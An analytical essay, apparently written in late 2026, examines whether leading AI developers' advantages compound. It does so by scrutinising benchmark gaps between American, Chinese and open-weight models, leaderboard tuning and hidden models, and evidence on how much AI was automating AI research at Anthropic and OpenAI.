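The gap reopened seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5 on the measure SemiAnalysis uses, but by then GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model. This weakens the argument from convergence a little, because catching a leader that has slowed down is weaker evidence about compounding than catching one moving at full speed.

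Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. For January to late May 2026, it puts the gap at four months and 8 points. The difference is small, and the 90% confidence interval for the 8 points, 7 to 11, just includes the earlier figure.

The best open models have mostly been Chinese, yet the measured lag is four months for open models and an average of seven months for Chinese ones. The two figures cover different periods, but much of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. In the open-closed comparison, Epoch AI repeatedly draws new samples from the benchmark results and recalculates every score. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's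 main score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks has narrowed. According to NDTV, open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV doesn't mention that the comparison covers only cyber tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than it was overall.

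### The readings side by side

The table lists the main readings in order of date. The final column compares the latest reading with the one before it.

| Comparison | Measure | Readings | Latest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | Arena (Stanford HAI) | OpenAI 205 points above Google (early 2023); top four within 97 (early 2025); top four within 22 (March 2026) | Narrower |
| American companies | ECI (Epoch AI) | GPT-4 in front for about a year (2023–24); four companies within about 4 points (May 2026) | Narrower |
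| US over China | Arena (Stanford HAI) | More than 300 points (early 2023); 5 (February 2025); 39 (March 2026) | Wider |
| US over China | ECI (Epoch AI) | 14 months (May 2024); 7 on average (2023–25); reportedly 6 to 7 (autumn 2026) | Close to the average |
| US over China | Government tests (CAISI) | 8 months (April 2026); 6 (June 2026) | Narrower, but on different tests |
| US over China | LiveBench (The Next Web) | 10–15% (average over the previous year); 6% (July 2026) | Narrower |
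| US over China | Intelligence Index (Tom's Hardware for November) | 3 points (February 2026); 3 (August 2026); 18 (November 2026) | Much wider |
| Closed over open | Arena (Stanford HAI) | 174 points (May 2023); 7 (August 2024); 49 (March 2026) | Wider |
| Closed over open | ECI (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average (2023 to October 2025); 4 (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| Closed over open | UK cyber tests (NDTV) | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025); 4 to 7 (mid-2026) | Narrower |

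The measures that go back to 2023 all show followers catching up quickly in the first two years. American rivals drew level with OpenAI, and Chinese and open-weight models went from far behind to within months of the leaders. Only the comparison among American companies fits a simple pattern of convergence up to 2026. On Arena, the gaps for Chinese and open-weight models were smallest in 2024 and early 2025.

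The first premise of the argument from convergence, that frontier developers have converged since 2023, is therefore true if measured from 2023, but doubtful for Chinese developers if measured from early 2025. A comparison that starts at GPT-4's release starts from an unusually large lead, and most of the decline from that lead happened early.

### Which way the gap moved in 2026

The first disagreement of the year concerned CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's chart to show that the American lead kept widening, and contrasted this with the Intelligence Index, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. The report's text puts the American lead at roughly eight months, which it treats as the usual distance, and does not claim that the lead is widening.

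The chart and the text can both be right, because a score gap can grow while the time lag stays the same. The Decoder also suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them. It could still have preferred kinds of test on which American models tend to do well.

By July the discussion had reversed, largely because of Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less. It suggested that an expected American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Kimi K3 also ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes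 technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had released better models.

This rise and fall partly reflects when models are released. Between releases, a follower's lag grows by one day every day, then drops suddenly when the follower releases something better. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on 20 April 2026. If no better Chinese model had followed, the lag would have passed six months by the end of May, even with no further progress in the United States. The score gap also moves in jumps, narrowing when a Chinese company releases a better model and widening when an American one does.

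The July headlines therefore appeared when the gap was probably near its smallest. Comparing the gap at similar points in the cycle is fairer. When GLM-5 came out in February, it was 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the Intelligence Index. In August, GLM-5.3 was also 3 points behind the American model it was compared with. On this evidence, Chinese developers kept pace over those six months. The UK cyber tests do suggest that they gained ground, but those tests compare ranges of several months and cover only one skill.

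The 18-point gap in November is too large for ordinary timing alone to explain, but part of it may come from a change in the index. Scores on different versions of the Intelligence Index are not comparable. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GLM-5.2 scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* lists them at 51 and 39 on version 4.3, so the gap grew from 10 points to 12 although neither model had changed.

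If this pair is typical, the change to version 4.3 explains only a small part of the growth from 3 points to 18. Method changes may explain more of it, because Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis changed its method in the weeks before the November reading and that Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added tests. Still, the order of the models also suggests that the American lead grew. In July, only two American models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked above Kimi K3. In November, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American lead probably did grow in the autumn, but the amount is uncertain.

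The change looks smaller when the gap is measured in months. Tom's Hardware attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of six to seven months, which is close to the average for 2023 to 2025 and well within the earlier range of four to 14. That estimate predates Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have been longer by late November. The article also mentions a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier.

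The nine-month lag in the article's headline is a projection of what might happen if export controls and stricter measures against distillation slow Chinese developers. Even that would be shorter than the 14-month lag Epoch AI recorded in May 2024, from which Chinese developers recovered within a year.

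## Whether a narrow gap in scores is a narrow gap in capability

The trackers measure gaps between scores, so the argument from convergence also needs its second premise, that converging scores mean converging capability. Whether that premise holds depends on what a point on each scale means, how hard the tests are, whether developers trained for them, and which models and companies the trackers count.

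### What an Arena point is worth

Only the difference between two Arena ratings affects the predicted result of a vote. If the higher-rated model is d points ahead, its expected share of the votes, ignoring ties, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford HAI's percentage leads mean little, because lowering every rating by 1,000 would turn the United States' 2.7% lead over China in March 2026 into 8.4% without changing the predicted votes. GPT-4's 15.2% lead over Vicuna in 2023 has the same problem.

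Even a vote share doesn't show how much more one model can do than another. Suppose two models answer 89% of visitors' questions equally well, so votes on those questions split evenly, and the better model wins every vote on the other 11%. It gets about 56% of the votes overall, a lead of about 39 rating points. A slight advantage on every question would produce the same lead, so nobody could tell from the ratings that these two models are far apart on hard questions.

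Mistral's gap on Arena may understate how far it trails in capability. In March 2026 its best model was 87 points behind Anthropic's, so voters would still have preferred it to Anthropic's nearly four times in ten. In late April Mistral released Medium 3.5, which scored 19 points below the best model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 had scored slightly higher than Medium 3.5 on that index 16 months earlier.

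An American lead of 460 points on CAISI's scale doesn't contradict a lead of 39 on Arena. On both scales, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, but CAISI measures the odds of completing a task, while Arena measures the odds of winning a vote.

### Tests that have become too easy

When two models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores can't show how far apart they are. By CAISI's formula, if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99.8% of the time, and the gap is less than 3 points even though the difference in ability is the same.

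Real results show the same pattern. In July 2026 CAISI published scores for GLM-5.2 and for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April under a restricted programme, Project Glasswing.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | −2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
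| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's code) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

The two models score almost the same on the first three tests, and GLM-5.2 leads on one. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The choice of prompt could therefore affect scores more than the choice between the two models.

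Averaging many tests into an index doesn't remove the problem. If two models differ by 20 points on each of ten equally weighted tests, the index shows a gap of 20. If both models then reach the maximum score on five tests, the gap falls to 10, although they still differ by 20 points on each of the other five. Organisations sometimes replace easy tests, which can make gaps jump, as some gaps did with version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index.

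Epoch AI designed the ECI to handle easy tests better. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains that Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% on each benchmark and how sharply scores rise with capability. A test that every leading model passes therefore has little influence on their ranking. But Epoch AI also updates existing models' scores as new results come in, and the changes can be large.

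The American companies were probably less close on the ECI than the May 2026 table suggested. The four American models that were about 4 points apart in that table are 9 points apart in Epoch AI's data from 1 September, a gap equal to nearly eight months of progress. The models hadn't changed, but GPT-5.5 Pro's score had risen by 2.4 points and Muse Spark's had fallen by about 2.5. On the later figures, Muse Spark was 6 points behind the best model when Meta released it, about twice as far as it had seemed. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6 also grew, from nearly 8 points to nearly 11.

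The choice of tests can matter as much as their difficulty. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is good at coding. It did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

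Chinese companies had also been improving faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since the autumn of 2025. Because the index stops at 100, further gains might be harder for the American leaders. To test this, scaling01 stretched the scale to undo the compression near the top. Moonshot AI and Z.ai still reached higher peak rates of improvement, so the ceiling doesn't explain their rapid progress.

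### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI's two figures for open-weight models in early 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, seem inconsistent. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule that an open model has caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples drawn from the benchmark results. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even when its main score is a few points lower.

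On 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch AI's analysis, Kimi K2.6 was just over six months behind the frontier by its main score, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level the previous November. However, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro beat it by only about 2 to 3 points. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher than each of them in 5% of the samples, it counts as level with the frontier until 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and its lag is less than four months.

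Over the whole period, requiring a higher main score raises the average lag from four months to six. The remaining difference of about a month is small enough that it could come from the uneven timing of releases. The highest score rises in steps, and a follower that reaches one step gets credit for all the time until the next.

Four months therefore understates the open models' lag, and six or seven is a better estimate. The 5% rule can also make the lag look shorter when the data is worse, because a follower can win 5% of the samples more easily when the scores are less certain.

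Lags were even less reliable when the frontier was barely moving. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.3 in June 2024, just below GPT-4's 126.2, so by a strict comparison it still trailed a model released almost 15 months earlier. One more point would have put it ahead of GPT-4 and cut its lag to about three months, because no model had beaten GPT-4's score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024.

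### Models trained for the test

A test is contaminated if its questions end up in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions, by choosing training data and model versions that lead to high scores on it. If followers do more of this than leaders, their scores make them look closer to the leaders in capability than they are.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models, and found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had 10 private models on the site in the first three months of that year.

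Singh and colleagues tested how much a company could gain by submitting more than one version of a model. They submitted two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, a difference almost as large as the American lead over China in March 2026. However, the margins of error overlap in both pairs, so some or all of the difference could be luck. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

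LMArena, the company that runs Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as people continue to vote on the model. It also said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

Both sides are partly right. New votes remove the luck that must explain the whole difference in score between two identical copies of a model, but they don't remove a real difference in how much voters like two versions. A company that tests many versions can still find the one voters like best.

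Llama 4 shows how far such tuning can go. Meta announced a rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (Willison, 2025). LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences (Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked only 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Critics also suggested that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, which Meta disputed.

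Arena's rules seem to have favoured large companies, whether they were ahead or behind. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena may therefore have exaggerated the lead of the big closed developers over open models.

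Public benchmarks with fixed questions may be biased in favour of the followers. Epoch AI writes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers tune more aggressively to public tests. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found that the model performed well below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote.

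DeepSeek V4 Pro also looked much closer to the frontier on DeepSeek's chosen tests than on CAISI's. The software test results in CAISI's report seem to suggest tuning. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81% on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench.

However, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 73% on the public test and 41% on PortBench. Both companies may have tuned their models to the public test, or PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. CAISI's results are good evidence that the tests DeepSeek chose made its model look better than it is, but they don't show that the model was trained on the questions.

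Tuning to benchmarks changes the gap in scores only if one side does more of it. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, calls subtle tuning to benchmarks "the industry standard" and reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It says Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because good results directly affect its share price. If that is right, tuning makes Z.ai look somewhat closer to the leaders than it is, but the article doesn't estimate by how much.

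### Models that companies hold back

Public rankings also miss models that companies use internally or share with only a few customers. LMArena's September 2025 policy limits its leaderboard to generally available models. The ECI covers only models with enough public benchmark results, and Epoch AI cites this as another reason the gap between open and closed models may be larger than it looks.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer's staff having early access to a capable model. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its restricted launch on 7 April. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, with a range of 158 to 166, about the same as Claude Fable 5's. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so its staff may have had a model of that level three and a half months before the public did, though the version they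 used in February may have been weaker.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, it scored about 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best publicly ranked model. Counting Mythos Preview would widen the score gap to about 9 points but leave the time lag at about five months.

A hidden model affects the measured lag only when a follower reaches its level. If current trends continue, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, 11 months after its restricted launch. That is about twice the lag scaling01 found by looking back from Kimi K3.

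Chinese companies hold models back too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai planned to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while security partners tested the model. The delay hid very little, because subscribers could already use the model and Artificial Analysis had already scored it. Only comparisons based on the weights' release date would be off, by about two weeks.

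The difference in how long each side waits to release its models distorts the measured time lag. If American companies hold a model for three months and Chinese companies for two weeks, the real lag is about two and a half months longer than the measured one. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases models within days, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. This is an informed guess that nobody outside the companies can check.

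If these delays stayed the same, they would lengthen every lag equally without affecting the trend. But if American companies started waiting longer to release models in 2026, Chinese companies would appear to be catching up even if they weren't. Unreleased models also matter to whether leads compound, because a company's researchers can use its best internal model long before customers or rivals can.

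### Choosing the winners afterwards

A comparison of today's leading companies leaves out those that fell behind. Economists had a similar dispute about countries. In his 1986 paper *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, William Baumol compared 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. Those that started with lower productivity had grown faster, so the countries' productivity levels had converged.

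J. Bradford De Long replied in 1988 that these were countries that had become rich by the end of the period, so a country that looked promising in 1870 and then stagnated had little chance of being included. He instead chose countries that had been relatively rich in 1870, dropping Japan and adding seven others, including Argentina, Chile, Ireland and Spain. Most of the evidence for convergence then disappeared. He also warned about errors in the early data, since a country whose 1870 income is underestimated will seem to have grown faster than it did.

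Epoch AI's September data allow a similar test of AI companies. At the end of July 2023, the five with the highest scores were OpenAI (126.2), Anthropic (119.5), Stability AI (116.8), Google (114.7) and Meta (113.6). Stability AI's entry was an adapted version of Meta's Llama 2, and the data contain no later model from the company. The other four converged, with the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowing from 12.6 points to 7.3 by mid-August 2026. A comparison that started with today's leaders would have left out Stability AI.

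Choosing the companies a year later gives quite a different result. In late July 2024, seven companies in the data had a model within six points of the highest score. Anthropic led both then and in August 2026.

| Company | Points behind Anthropic, 24 July 2024 | Points behind Anthropic, 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Google | 2.8 | 5.4 |
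| Alibaba | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4 | 7.3 |

Every company except OpenAI fell further behind in points, partly because the frontier was moving faster by 2026. But several also fell further behind in time. Google's lag grew from three and a half months to just over five, Meta's from one month to six, and Mistral's from three and a half months to almost 20.

The economist Danny Quah raised another problem in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993). In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton noticed that unusually tall parents tend to have children closer to average height. An extreme result is partly luck, so the next one is usually less extreme. But other people become the new extremes, so this pattern doesn't mean that heights are becoming more alike. Quah argued that slower growth among countries that start ahead likewise doesn't prove convergence. Showing convergence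 requires measuring whether the spread across all countries has narrowed.

Starting the AI comparison with GPT-4's unusually large lead carries the same risk, because that lead was likely to shrink somewhat even if the usual spread between companies stayed the same. The table above has the opposite bias. Companies chosen because their scores were close in July 2024 were probably close partly by luck, so some of them were likely to drift apart.

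Meta's record fits ordinary ups and downs fairly well. Meta was 1 point behind in July 2024, nearly 12 behind when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and about 7 behind in August 2026. Mistral's 20-point gap is too large to explain this way. A compounding lead would produce a gap like that, but Mistral also had far less money than the leaders, which could produce the same result without compounding.

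### The findings that hold up

The big changes of 2023 and 2024 remain after these corrections. OpenAI's early 205-point lead over Google on Arena was about five times the difference that Singh and colleagues found between two versions of one model. The four big American companies already near the top in 2023 are closer together on the ECI than they were then, even on Epoch AI's less favourable September figures. At the end of 2023 the best Chinese models had not reached GPT-4's level, but by 2026 they were passing models released about half a year earlier. The real lag may be a few months longer if American companies wait longer before releasing their models.

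Claims that Chinese developers had reached parity are much weaker. A lead of 5 Arena points could easily be due to chance, and Kimi K3's lag was more than three times as long on the ECI as on the Intelligence Index. It is also uncertain whether the gap widened or narrowed in 2026, because Epoch AI's revisions alone changed the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 by 3 points. The second premise is therefore reasonable for changes of 200 Arena points or a dozen ECI points, but not for 40 Arena points or 3 ECI points.

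## Whether AI was speeding up AI research while the gaps narrowed

The gaps between leading AI developers narrowed in 2023 and 2024, but AI may have done too little of the research in those years to compound any developer's lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures that allow a rough check of when AI was contributing to research, though each company was measuring its own work.

### How much of the work AI did

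Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. An agent is a model that can run code and carry out a series of steps by itself. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase before the launch, and more than 80% in May 2026. The number of lines each engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines regardless of quality.

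Most of the narrowing came before any of this. By February 2025 the best Chinese model had nearly caught up with the best American one on Arena, and several companies had passed GPT-4. If other developers were like Anthropic, AI wrote very little of the code behind those models.

Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic has a second measure intended to cover the rest. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3 the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area that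 Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

The index and the code figures measure different things. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code in May 2026, three months after it had led almost none of the research. The index is also a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Claude's share probably did rise, since the jump from under 1% to 26% is so large, but the exact figure could be well off.

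OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

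People still directed much of the work. In the six months before OpenAI's report, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote (Anthropic) | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
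| Research that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agent workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

Automated AI research had therefore not clearly begun at either company by September 2026. AI occasionally helped researchers in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 it became capable of serious programming. The dates in the reply based on timing are correct.

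One weakness is that AI could speed up research substantially without doing most of it, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for overlooking. If partial automation is enough to make leads compound, the effect should have begun before Claude led a quarter of the work. It therefore matters how much faster research was actually going.

### Whether the research went faster

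In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated estimates in such surveys.

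By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This can be consistent with the poll because research also depends on chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff likewise account for a third of research effort and everything else stays the same, quadrupling their output multiplies total effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.

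Anthropic's tests suggest the gains are largest when someone has already set the goal. In one test, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another project, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

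Evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a session off course and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The rise is more informative than the 64% itself, because every model was tested on the same moments. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than researchers in general.

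Anthropic argues that research could keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. OpenAI draws a more cautious conclusion. As AI takes over some tasks, the tasks it can't do take up a larger share of researchers' time and limit how much research speeds up overall. Suppose the 26% of research Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now takes none. If everything else takes as long as before, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks would raise that figure, but a shortage of chips could lower it.

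Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July 2026. However, an AI classifier graded the results, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had far more computing power too. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures.

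Public scores show no clear acceleration from AI research either. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. It rose 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini, released that month, to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The straight-line rise in the highest score counts against AI having sped up AI research greatly by the middle of 2026, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms add about 7 points a year. If AI had made that part of progress 50% faster from the start of February 2026, the highest score in early June would have been only 1.2 points higher. That is small compared with Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new leading model at that time, which was 8 points wide. Staff and computing power were also growing,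 so the straight line doesn't show how much AI would have contributed if both had stayed fixed.

The clearest acceleration came earlier, in April 2024, when progress in the best ECI score sped up by 90%, according to Epoch AI. Developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, at roughly the same time. Claude was then writing almost none of Anthropic's code. New methods can evidently speed up progress without much research by AI, so another acceleration would not by itself prove that AI was improving AI.

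### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how much AI would have to help researchers before progress could sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the condition is met when

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, chips for experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

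For the last quantity, one unit of algorithmic progress means multiplying efficiency by about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms, which adds an estimated 6.5 ECI points. The estimate is based on how scores rise with training compute, so it assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on a model.

No one has a good measurement of the gain in research effort per ECI point. Given the other two values, the gain has to exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15%.

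Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. When the return to research is 1, maintaining the same percentage growth from that higher level takes roughly 15% more research effort, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. At the threshold, the better model supplies exactly that much extra effort, so progress continues at the same rate without more staff or chips. Progress speeds up if the model supplies more.

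Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Claude Opus 4.8, which they put one ECI point above Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. In Epoch AI's September figures, the two models are 1.8 points apart, so the productivity gain would have to be nearer 30%.

They then estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Evidence from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Cunningham and colleagues therefore start from no gain and use the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.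 On these figures, the feedback has a little over half the required strength.

The estimate mixes two models, since the fourfold gain refers to Mythos Preview and the 16 points to Opus 4.8. The blogger scaling01 puts Mythos Preview's score at about 161, which is 19 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and would lower the estimate to 7%. Other reasonable changes affect the estimate more. The table changes one assumption at a time.

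| Assumption | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% |
| Staff output really only doubled | 15% | 4% |
| Staff account for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

In two of these cases the feedback is already strong enough. The case with tenfold growth in efficiency isn't far-fetched, because that figure is a published estimate. The opposite change, faster growth in research effort, also has some support. The paper quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation could not include this growth because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the share is.

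The last row matters because 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. The last eight points cover roughly the models since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and the amount of code each engineer merged grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. The whole gain is unlikely to have come in those months, but a large part of it may have. If staff output only doubled, though, the gain would be just 9% per point even if all of it came in the last eight points.

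In their note for METR, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is weak evidence that the feedback was still below the threshold in mid-2026. It is better evidence about 2023 and 2024, when AI helped researchers much less.

### How far the record should change someone's mind

The convergence of 2023 to 2025 is evidence against compounding, but much stronger evidence against some kinds than others. A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose someone starts by giving equal probability to three hypotheses:

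1. Leads compound even when people do the research.
2. Leads compound only when AI does most of the research.
3. Leads never compound.

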